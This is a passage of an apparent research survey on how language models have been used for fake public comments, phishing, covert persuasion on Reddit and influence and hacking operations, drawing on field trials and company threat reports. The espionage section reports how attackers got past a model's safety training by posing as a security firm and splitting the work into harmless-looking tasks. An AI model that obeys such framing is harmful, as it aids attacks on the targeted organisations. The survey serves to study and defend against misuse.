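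Weiss defended the trial as a demonstration in the public interest, and warned that criminal penalties for such submissions would stop researchers from exposing weaknesses while attackers carried on. That defence covers only part of what he found, because only the website had to be tested live. His *Investigation Plan* lists the submission of comments and the test of readers as separate studies, and describes a version of the reader test in which nobody submits anything. A few dozen comments would probably have shown that the website accepted automated submissions, but not that it would eventually block an address or that the block would make little difference.

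The agency was understanding and supported the withdrawal. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who edited the journal that published the paper, told the *Harvard Gazette* that several groups in the federal government were making changes because of it, but did not say which groups or what changes. The agency told *Wired* in 2021 that it had added safeguards in response to the trial, but declined to describe them. The trial seems to have had some effect, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

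### Letters to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner, both at Cornell University, ran an experiment on state legislators in 2020. They had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health, policing and taxes. For each side of each issue, they gave GPT-3 one of these letters and had it write 100 new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails, about half written by the students and half by GPT-3, to more than 7,100 legislators. Each legislator received about five, under names made by combining common American first names and surnames.

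The offices answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's, as Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, reports for Cornell. That is roughly 2,800 replies against 2,500. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it varied by subject:

| Issue | Replies to GPT-3's letters compared with the students' |
|---|---|
| Gun control | Virtually the same rate |
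| Health | Virtually the same rate |
| Education | Somewhat higher, but not statistically significant |
| Policing, reproductive rights and taxes | Lower, by no more than about 4 percentage points |

GPT-3 made mistakes in some of the letters. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Another, supposedly from a gun owner, began as if arguing for one side and then drifted. Kreps and Kriner pointed out that someone would have to read every letter to catch such errors, which makes the whole process harder to automate.

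### What a reply means

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, because a busy legislator would presumably not answer a clearly robotic message. They borrowed the method from studies of discrimination, in which researchers send politicians the same email under different names, such as Hispanic or Muslim ones, and compare the response rates. Those studies are about the replies themselves, because a constituent who gets no answer has received worse service. In the GPT-3 trial, a reply is only indirect evidence of what the office believed about the letter.

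An office can reply to a letter without believing that a real constituent wrote it. The legislator who heard from Rebecca Johnson agreed with her about gun rights, but also asked whether Rebecca was really her name and requested a meeting in person, in a reply quoted in Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). A simple count of replies would include this one as a success for GPT-3. Some legislators, though, were clearly taken in. One wrote a personal answer to "Margaret", an invented 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, and thanked her for urging support for reproductive rights.

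A missing reply is just as hard to interpret. The offices ignored nearly 83% of the students' letters, so most of GPT-3's unanswered letters probably went unanswered for ordinary reasons, such as a full inbox. If some offices spotted and deleted fakes, this would lower GPT-3's response rate only slightly. Its rate was about two points lower than the students', which might be due to such deletions or to the students writing slightly more engaging letters.

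The comparison also depends on the students, who were not constituents of most of the legislators they wrote to. Some legislators told the researchers afterwards that they recognised fakes by the lack of local detail, and a few represented such small districts that an unfamiliar name was enough. Cornell students writing to legislators all over the country had much the same disadvantage as GPT-3. The trial therefore shows that offices treated GPT-3's letters almost like those of a competent human campaigner with no local knowledge. It probably overstates how well the model would compare with real constituents.

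Someone who wants to mislead a legislature may not need staff to believe each letter. Staff who tally mail by subject would count a generated letter unless they had a reason to throw it out. Kreps and Kriner did not measure these tallies or whether any legislator changed position.

University regulators gave the project an extra review because of the deception, according to Gothamist, and the researchers told some of the legislators about it afterwards. The trial made little work for each office, but together the offices sent about 5,300 replies to people who did not exist. Erickson (2023) objected to the trial in *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* after hearing about it from a West Virginia legislator. He wrote that artificial intelligence had generated all of the letters, but students had written half of them.

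Kreps and Kriner probably could not have asked for consent without spoiling the result, since an office that expects fake letters reads its mail differently. A survey of legislative staff would have tested whether they could spot GPT-3's letters, but not whether they would try to. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings, and their accounts of the trial do not mention any legislature that changed how it handles mail.

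### Phishing exercises before ChatGPT

Many employers train staff by sending them fake phishing emails. Management knows about the exercise, but the recipients do not know which message is fake. Phishing researchers can therefore get an institution's permission to test people who are off their guard, an option Weiss did not use.

*Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021), presented at a security conference in August 2021, reports three authorised phishing exercises by a team from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The team compared emails from a largely automated process using GPT-3 with emails written by its own specialists. Each kind of email went to 25 people in one exercise, 117 in another and 10 in the third.

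SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input* reports that the automated process clearly did better in two exercises and narrowly lost the third. It also quotes a click rate of up to 60% for personalised emails. However, Lim and colleagues sent these emails to only 5, 10 and 2 people, whom they had picked because they seemed susceptible in the first round. A 60% click rate in the group of five would mean that three people clicked. The team had no human comparison for the second round because the specialists' emails had done so poorly in the first.

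GPT-3's emails still needed editing. One cited a relevant Singaporean privacy law, which made the message more convincing, but also set a deadline that had already passed. The team reported that the process saved time, which is probably a more reliable finding than the click rates. They also noted that OpenAI reviewed its customers fairly strictly, whereas some other providers gave anyone immediate access.

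### Phishing after ChatGPT

In early 2023, Fredrik Heiding of Harvard, with Schneier and other colleagues, recruited 112 people around a university for *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that some would be phishing emails or that their clicks would be recorded. The university's ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained everything at the end. Emails written by GPT-4 drew more clicks than an ordinary phishing email but far fewer than one that followed a set of expert rules.

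A year later, Heiding repeated the exercise with another team, newer models and 101 people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), a program looked up each person online and wrote to them individually. This time the automated emails and the human experts' email had the same click rate, 54%. Letting a person correct the program's work raised the rate only to 56%.

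These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, on a subject suited to students and researchers in general, whereas the model wrote a separate email to each person. The trial therefore shows that a model with research on each person could roughly match an expert without it. The participants had agreed to receive targeted emails of some kind, which may have made them more likely to click than employees who weren't expecting any.

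Later trials used whole organisations. *Lateral phishing* means phishing from inside an organisation, such as from a colleague's hijacked account. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial on roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. Emails written by a model were as effective as those written by people, and sometimes more effective. The emails were templates sent to many employees, so the trial did not test personalised messages.

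*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative trial. The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular training. Some employees received a generic email written by a person or a model, and others received one that a model had personalised using public information about them. For another 100 employees, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing wrote individual emails, spending seven minutes on each. The table compares the click rates with those from the two smaller trials.

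| Trial | Generic email | Email by an expert | Email by a model | Model with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023, 112 people | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024, 101 people | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026, 7,741 people | About 4%, whether by a person or a model | 24.2% | 10.0% | Not tested |

At Braunschweig, a model offered no advantage for generic emails. Its personalised emails did about two and a half times as well as the generic ones, but the specialist's personalised emails did even better. The specialist and the model had the same kind of information, so the comparison is fairer than Heiding's. However, Czybik and colleagues deliberately used modest open-weight models on their own machines, while Heiding's team used a leading commercial model, so the gap may be due as much to the models as to the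 experts.

Employees with the longest profiles clicked much less often than those with short or medium ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the model copied less from long profiles into its emails, so having more information about a person did not necessarily make the message more personal. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email, though the evidence for this is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion had also found that extra information about a person did little to make messages more persuasive.

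An automated email cost about three cents, so at a click rate of 10% an attacker would pay about 30 cents per click, whereas the specialist needed about half an hour of work per click. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease this trade-off, and the Braunschweig trial supports them fairly directly. The trial also supports Musser's point about open-weight models, because no provider could have noticed what the team was doing.

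The click rates may understate or overstate those of a real attack. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by the Berlin research institute behind the trial, argues that the true effect is probably larger, since the employees had received training and a warning that an exercise was coming. But the team also had the university's spam filter let all the emails through, and it would block some of a real attacker's. Heiding's team found that many email programs blocked the ordinary spam it first tried as a control. A click also usually does no harm until the victim enters a password or opens a file.

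The university's management and staff council insisted on the warning, even though it made the result less realistic. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise and how to recognise such emails. The generic emails drew fewer clicks than similar ones in the university's 2024 exercises, which had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The training may be working, but holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. Czybik and colleagues deposited their code as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2025) but share it only with security institutions and academic researchers.

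### A blog, a Reddit account and a 4chan bot

Some people ran tests on the public with no institution, comparison group or review board. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, used another person's access to GPT-3 to run a blog under a false name. He wrote the headlines and openings, and GPT-3 wrote most of the rest. Porr chose self-help and productivity as topics because such posts don't need much rigorous argument. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular among programmers, and the blog drew more than 26,000 visitors before he disclosed GPT-3's role. A few commenters had guessed it, but other users voted their comments down.

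Porr's blog is evidence that strangers will choose to read text by GPT-3 without being paid, which the survey experiments could not show. But it is only one success, and Porr selected the topics and posts. Nobody knows how many similar blogs went unreported because they found no readers.

In the autumn of 2020, an account called thegentlemetre spent about a week answering questions on Reddit with text from GPT-3. It posted as often as once a minute. People noticed this speed before they noticed the writing, and it eventually led a programmer, Philip Winston, to investigate. Other users had replied to the posts, including some about suicide, as if a person had written them. The text came from an app called Philosopher AI. The account was easy to stop because it depended on the app's access to the model, and the app's developer cut it off once he knew. The owner stayed anonymous, so the account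 may have been a prank rather than a demonstration.

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and antisemitic abuse. In 2022 his bots used the model to post more than 30,000 messages there within days. Users grew suspicious of an account that seemed to post from the Seychelles at all hours, and argued about whether it was a bot, a team or a government. The bots were an example of what McGuffie and Newhouse had worried about, unregulated models writing for extremist forums.

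Kilcher called it a prank and pointed out that the board was already full of such material. Critics replied that no university ethics board would have allowed him to expose people, possibly including teenagers, to thousands of hateful messages without their knowledge. He also put the model online for anyone to download, and the hosting company, Hugging Face, disabled the downloads. Several hundred researchers signed a letter condemning the release. The live test showed how users behaved once they suspected a bot, but little else that he could not have learned by showing people samples.

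### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a much more systematic trial on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. They posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, sex, location and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards. The moderators made it public in April 2025.

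The researchers' draft paper reported that the models earned deltas three to six times as often as human users did. This would fill an important gap, since the people on the forum were not paid and had raised the subjects themselves. But people award deltas in public, partly as a courtesy, and usually within minutes or hours of an argument. The human commenters were not chosen at random for comparison, and users of a forum for changing one's mind are presumably easier to persuade than most people. The researchers decided not to publish after the protests, so the finding never went through the usual scrutiny.

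The comments caused particular anger because the models had posed as, among others, a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI use. The researchers had also told the models, falsely, that the users had given informed consent, so the models need not worry about the ethics.

The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently. The moderators answered that OpenAI had already tested its models with posts copied from the same forum, without writing to anyone on it. The researchers were partly right, because OpenAI's method would not have shown how people respond to arguments about their own opinions, but it could answer part of the question without harming anyone. The hidden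 persuasion trial by Velez and colleagues was another compromise, since its participants had signed up for a study. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed that trial exempt from further review.

A Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the Reddit project in advance and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the site's rules. Its advice was not binding. The researchers later changed the design to include personalised arguments and did not consult the committee again. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

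Reddit had removed 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts before the moderators made the experiment public. The company then banned the other 13 and threatened legal action. In May 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would use outside services to check that some users were human.

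## Misuse recorded by the companies that run the models

A company that runs a language model on its own computers can see what its users ask for, including users with something to hide, whereas researchers who run trials choose what to send and to whom. OpenAI could not see how people used GPT-2, because they downloaded it and ran it themselves, so in 2019 it looked for public signs of misuse.

### Watching forums in 2019

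OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues treated public discussions of misuse as an early sign of what people might be developing in private. They found users discussing how GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, and a few who openly planned to misuse it, but nobody who had written code or instructions for doing so. Those who discussed misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement, which OpenAI's warnings had helped to attract.

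The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the two largest versions. It was weak evidence, because forum monitoring only catches people who discuss their plans in public. In the last week of October 2019, the Harvard student Max Weiss sent a federal agency a thousand comments written by GPT-2. About a week later, OpenAI reported that it had seen no significant action towards misuse. Weiss meant no harm, but someone who did could have done the same just as quietly.

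### What people did with GPT-3

GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could watch its users directly. In March 2022, less than two years after opening the API, OpenAI wrote that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. It had designed its rules and detection systems mainly for the risks researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content. Many of the cases it found were of other kinds, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which OpenAI had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

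The early forecasters had thought most about states and political movements. Sellers of false cures have a simpler motive and constantly need new advertisements. The racist role-play broke OpenAI's rules, but it deceived nobody if the user kept it private, so some of the hundreds of users may not have been misusing the model in the sense that researchers usually mean.

More people may have wanted to use GPT-3 for propaganda than OpenAI caught, because for most of this period it reviewed applicants and their products in advance, which gave propagandists good reason to stay away or lie. OpenAI also did not say how many of the hundreds of known offenders fell into each category. They were a small minority of GPT-3's users, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on such incidents that year. Its regular reports on misuse began only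 in 2024, and they describe selected cases instead of counting all of them.

### Why a limit on length did little

OpenAI ran a pilot study with a small number of customers to find out whether it could safely relax its cap on the length of GPT-3's output. The cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short texts that amplify misleading content, or draw people to it, could be a greater risk than long ones.

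OpenAI did not explain the result. One likely reason is that an advertisement for a fake medicine or an abusive comment is short enough to fit under any practical cap. Another is that a user who wants a long article can ask for it in pieces, as the Middlebury researchers did when they joined four of GPT-2's outputs into one text. A cap therefore mostly hinders people with honest reasons to write at length.

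The pilot is weak evidence about propaganda, because the customers had agreed to work with OpenAI and had little reason to break its rules. It tested whether ordinary customers behave worse without a cap, and OpenAI published no figures from it. Still, it is one of the few cases in which a company tested a safeguard and reported that it did not work.

### How companies find and attribute cases

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, jointly described five hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models for fairly ordinary work such as research, translation and fixing code, and Microsoft had seen no significant attack that relied on the models. In May 2024 OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five propaganda campaigns. Google published a survey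 of misuse of its Gemini models in January 2025, and Anthropic began publishing regular case studies the same year.

These companies typically begin with a few suspicious accounts. Investigators read what the users asked for, look for other accounts that seem to belong to the same people, and search the internet for the text the model produced. If they find a generated comment on social media, they can connect the user who generated it with the fake persona that posted it. Outside investigators have to start from the post and can rarely trace it back to the user.

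OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes a group of banned accounts whose users had written short comments in English and long news articles in Spanish. News sites in Latin America published the articles, in some cases crediting a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. The users kept to mainland Chinese business hours. The English tweets and the Spanish articles were about different subjects. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the company could not have connected them without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

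The clues vary in strength. Activity during business hours in Beijing could also come from Singapore, Manila or Perth. Many operators use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else, but they often still write their prompts in their own language. Social media companies sometimes supply another clue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that in one case that year, Instagram's public account information placed a supposed American freelance writer in Iran. Such evidence can identify a country with reasonable confidence but seldom an employer, so OpenAI tends to write that accounts "likely" originated in a country and to leave open whether a government was behind them.

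### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) while working at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. The examples for the first five of its six categories come from OpenAI's ratings. The sixth example is an operation that used no language model and was chosen because it fits the category's definition.

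| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese-linked comments about American technology policy, 2026 |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Iranian comments about the war with the United States, 2026 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Russian promotion of a sham Israeli institute, 2026 |
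| Four | Beyond social media, into the news media | Iranian articles under invented bylines, 2026 |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Russian operation in Latin America, 2026 |
| Six | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The rival protests in Houston that the Internet Research Agency brought about in 2016 |

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the Breakout Scale lets analysts compare operations without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed. This is its main attraction, because investigators can usually find out who repeated a story but not who believed it. A high rating therefore doesn't show that an operation persuaded anyone.

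The scale also does not measure the size of an audience. In October 2024 OpenAI placed Stop News, a campaign of likely Russian origin, in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI (2025) later reported that the campaign's main African account on X had 172 followers and that no post had more than four retweets. The campaign's 50 YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them. An article in a small news outlet can earn a campaign a higher rating than those views, even if hardly anyone reads the article.

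*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for operations that try to go viral but less well for others. Weiss's comments, for example, made up more than half of the comments the agency received, but they stayed on one government website, so they would have rated Category One unless the agency had acted on them.

### A Russian front in Latin America

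On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two campaigns that hid behind invented people and organisations. OpenAI named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a fictitious manager. Its operators mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

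The operators of the banned accounts used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In some cases, however, they had ChatGPT forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips, as *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports. Some of this material appeared online, and fact-checkers and officials felt they had to deny some of the false claims.

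People did much of the rest by traditional means. The operators ran a Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Under the name Mia Clark, they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. OpenAI found no sign that the researchers knew they were working for Russians.

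Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to spare propagandists the risk of hiring such people. These operators had a capable model and still took that risk, possibly because real researchers have names, careers and contacts that an editor can check, which a model can't supply.

The most successful episode took place in Peru. The operators told their superior that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as education officials in Lima and had instructed schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles associate Bandera, a nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s, with massacres of Polish civilians. Some schools had supposedly complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

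OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, the first time it had given an operation that rating. The news stories and the politician's reaction are public, so outsiders can check them. The evidence that schools complied comes largely from what the operators told their boss. If schools did hold these events on the orders of a fake official, the operation arguably belongs in Category Six, since that is a concrete action. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

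The Peru case, rated a Five in 2026, gives little support to the idea that AI had made propaganda much more effective, even though OpenAI's highest rating in May 2024 was a Two. The decisive step in Peru was a forged email to schools, which a person with decent Spanish could have written in a few minutes. OpenAI concluded that both of the campaigns it described in October 2026 closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

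### Propagandists and their paperwork

Like the Russian operators, a Chinese-linked group that OpenAI exposed in June 2025 used a chatbot for office work. It had ChatGPT write internal performance reviews of its own campaign, according to Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of accounts that asked the model to write and polish work reports.

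Forecasters had concentrated on what the public would read and given little attention to this use, which makes sense in hindsight. People employed to spread propaganda have managers to satisfy, and a language model makes it easier for them to exaggerate their successes at length.

These reports can help investigators but also mislead them. They can reveal targets, methods and a chain of command that no public post would show. If the Russian operators had written their reports themselves, OpenAI might have seen little more than some translations and a few forged documents. But the people who wrote the reports had good reason to exaggerate. For example, the Russian operators claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, a network that grew out of Yevgeny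 Prigozhin's organisations. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for another group's work.

### Iran's invented journalists

The Iranian campaign relied on the model much more for its published material. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors under seven false names, posing as Western journalists. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, from July 2025 to October 2026. The outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million followers on Facebook.

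The same people also generated batches of comments for social media, which attracted few views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. Both were produced with the same company's models and dealt with much the same subjects, but the articles spread further because editors with an existing readership published them. OpenAI found a similar pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed since early 2024. Those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

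This fits the sceptics' argument that distribution limits propaganda more than writing does, though good writing presumably helped get the articles past the editors. OpenAI compared the invented journalists to "Alice Donovan", a freelance writer whom a Russian campaign made up in 2017, long before language models could have helped with the writing. Such models probably let more people do this, but the case does not show how many of the articles the editors would have rejected if they had been written without one.

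OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm hired to spread propaganda, but could not identify the firm. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that such firms would handle a larger share of propaganda campaigns. In April 2025, Anthropic described a clearer example, a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas for several clients. Claude wrote some of the comments and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts, but none of the content went viral.

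### From propaganda to fraud and hacking

OpenAI's report of May 2024 dealt only with influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases that also included hacking, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, deceptive employment schemes and a "task scam" from Cambodia. In a task scam, criminals offer easy online work for good pay and then persuade the victims to hand over money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. This is roughly what Brundage and colleagues had expected, that automation would help attackers reach people whose language they did not speak.

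Most of these criminals used AI to speed up what they were already doing. In its next report under the same title, in October 2025, OpenAI concluded that they were adding AI to existing routines "rather than building new workflows around AI". Google had reached a similar conclusion about government-backed hackers at the start of that year.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much to demand from each, sometimes more than $500,000. Another criminal, who seemed unable to write working malicious software without Claude, sold such software online for $400 to $1,200. The second case is some of the best evidence in the companies' reports for Solaiman and colleagues' prediction that easy-to-use tools would let unskilled people do serious harm.

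These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because the companies choose which cases to publish. The companies favour organised groups, especially those linked to states, because these cases are more newsworthy and of most use to governments and other companies. The medical spam and racist role-play that surprised OpenAI in 2022 hardly appear in the later reports, though it is unlikely that people stopped producing them. The shift in the reports from propaganda to fraud and then to hacking may also reflect this selection. Some of the shift is probably real, because models learned to use software and carry out long tasks, which matters more to a hacker than to someone writing tweets.

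### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, against about 30 organisations. SecureWorld (2025) lists technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies among the targets. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. During an investigation of about ten days, Anthropic banned accounts and alerted affected organisations and the authorities.

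The model did more of the work in this campaign than in earlier cases, in which hackers had mostly asked models for advice or code and then done the work themselves. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points, for instance to approve the move from exploring a system to breaking into it.

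Claude's safety training should have prevented this. The hackers got around it by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by giving Claude small tasks that each looked harmless. Williams and colleagues had met the same difficulty in their test of election disinformation. In the espionage case, Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity across accounts, which supports Williams and colleagues' view that providers are most likely to catch such misuse this way.

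The model also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. Its results sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks, but it was judging the models of 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks.

The 80% to 90% figure covers only work done during the attacks, not the time and skill that went into building the system that directed Claude. Anthropic thought the group was well-resourced and professional. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI lets a skilled group attack more targets at once, as Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018, but it does not show that an amateur could have done the same.

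Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It did not publish its evidence, or technical details such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, which other security teams could have used to look for the same group. Several security researchers criticised the omission. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first said that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, when they had made thousands in total, often several per second. The error did not affect the main finding, but outsiders did not have the data to detect it.

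### What a company cannot see

A company can watch only its own users, so when a group divides its work among several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation and may not recognise it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more and more of the groups it banned seemed to use several models. One was the Stop News campaign, which had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another company's model. According to Lautman, the research group INPACT found invoices in July 2026 showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

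Musser's forecast that propagandists would leave monitored services for open-weight models is very hard to test. The companies' reports describe many operators who stayed or came back, but those who left have no record with any provider. Some groups chose a monitored service even though they had good alternatives. The Chinese-linked accounts that OpenAI banned in June 2026 used American AI to criticise American AI policy, although capable Chinese models were freely available. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as calling this ironic and saying it could not tell why they had done so. They may have chosen it because, as Musser also observed, propagandists care more about convenience than capability.

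Security companies can occasionally detect misuse of models they don't run. Google, which also investigates break-ins for clients, reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had used a malicious program against Ukraine that sent requests to an open-weight Chinese model. Google learned this by examining the program. Investigators can't trace propaganda the same way, because it leaves no such program on a victim's computer.

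The companies also probably catch careless operators more often than careful ones. An operator who asks a chatbot to summarise a covert campaign for their boss is easy to identify, whereas one who asks only for a translation of a news article looks like millions of other users. If more skilled operators are harder to catch, the reported cases will be clumsier and less effective than misuse in general.

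### Commercial interests and reasons for trust

The companies have a stake in what they report, but they can benefit from reports of both dangerous and clumsy attacks. A dangerous attack advertises how capable the model is, and Anthropic used the espionage case to argue that defenders need AI too. Customers and regulators are reassured by reports of clumsy attacks, which suggest that the company has misuse under control.

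*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two sets of accounts, and OpenAI had an unusually direct interest in both. One set had generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The other was connected to a network that was probably also behind false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres, and it presented the comments as an attempt to manipulate a debate about a foundation of American technological leadership. It acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns the public already had, though a reader could easily come away thinking that opposition to data centres was a Chinese invention. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

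Such admissions make the reports somewhat more credible. OpenAI repeatedly found that operations on its service had reached almost nobody, although a more alarming story would have attracted more attention. It also published its first Category Five rating, which was unlikely to reassure anyone worried about ChatGPT. Companies have little to gain by inventing cases of abuse of their products, and in these reports they usually leave the attribution open where the evidence is weak.

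Outsiders can also check part of the evidence. The Jerusalem Post (2026) searched for the invented journalists in the Iranian campaign and found several of their articles, including one on Israeli politics in *International Policy Digest*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) identified Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

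These checks work because propaganda has to appear in public. They confirm that the articles and the sham institute existed, but only OpenAI's own statements link them to particular ChatGPT accounts. Espionage is harder to check, since the victims seldom want publicity and the attackers try to leave no trace. Accepting Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign therefore requires much more trust in the company than accepting OpenAI's accounts of published propaganda.

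## Misuse observed from outside the companies

Outside researchers can see what an operation published and how its output changed over time, but not the account that generated a text. They may be able to show that the operators adopted a language model, that the operation then published more, or that readers changed their beliefs or votes as a result. People often conflate these findings, but each needs different evidence. A chatbot phrase left in an article can establish that someone used a model. Researchers need a record of what the operation published beforehand to show an increase in output, and a comparison with people who did not read the material to show an effect on readers.

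### A Russian site changes its method

The best-documented case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and invented its journalists. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that the site was part of a Russian influence operation. It had helped spread more than a dozen false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

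*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the articles that surrounded these stories. The operators took most of these articles from other outlets, probably to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. The researchers downloaded the site's posts before the BBC exposed it, and their numbering suggested that very few posts were missing. The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

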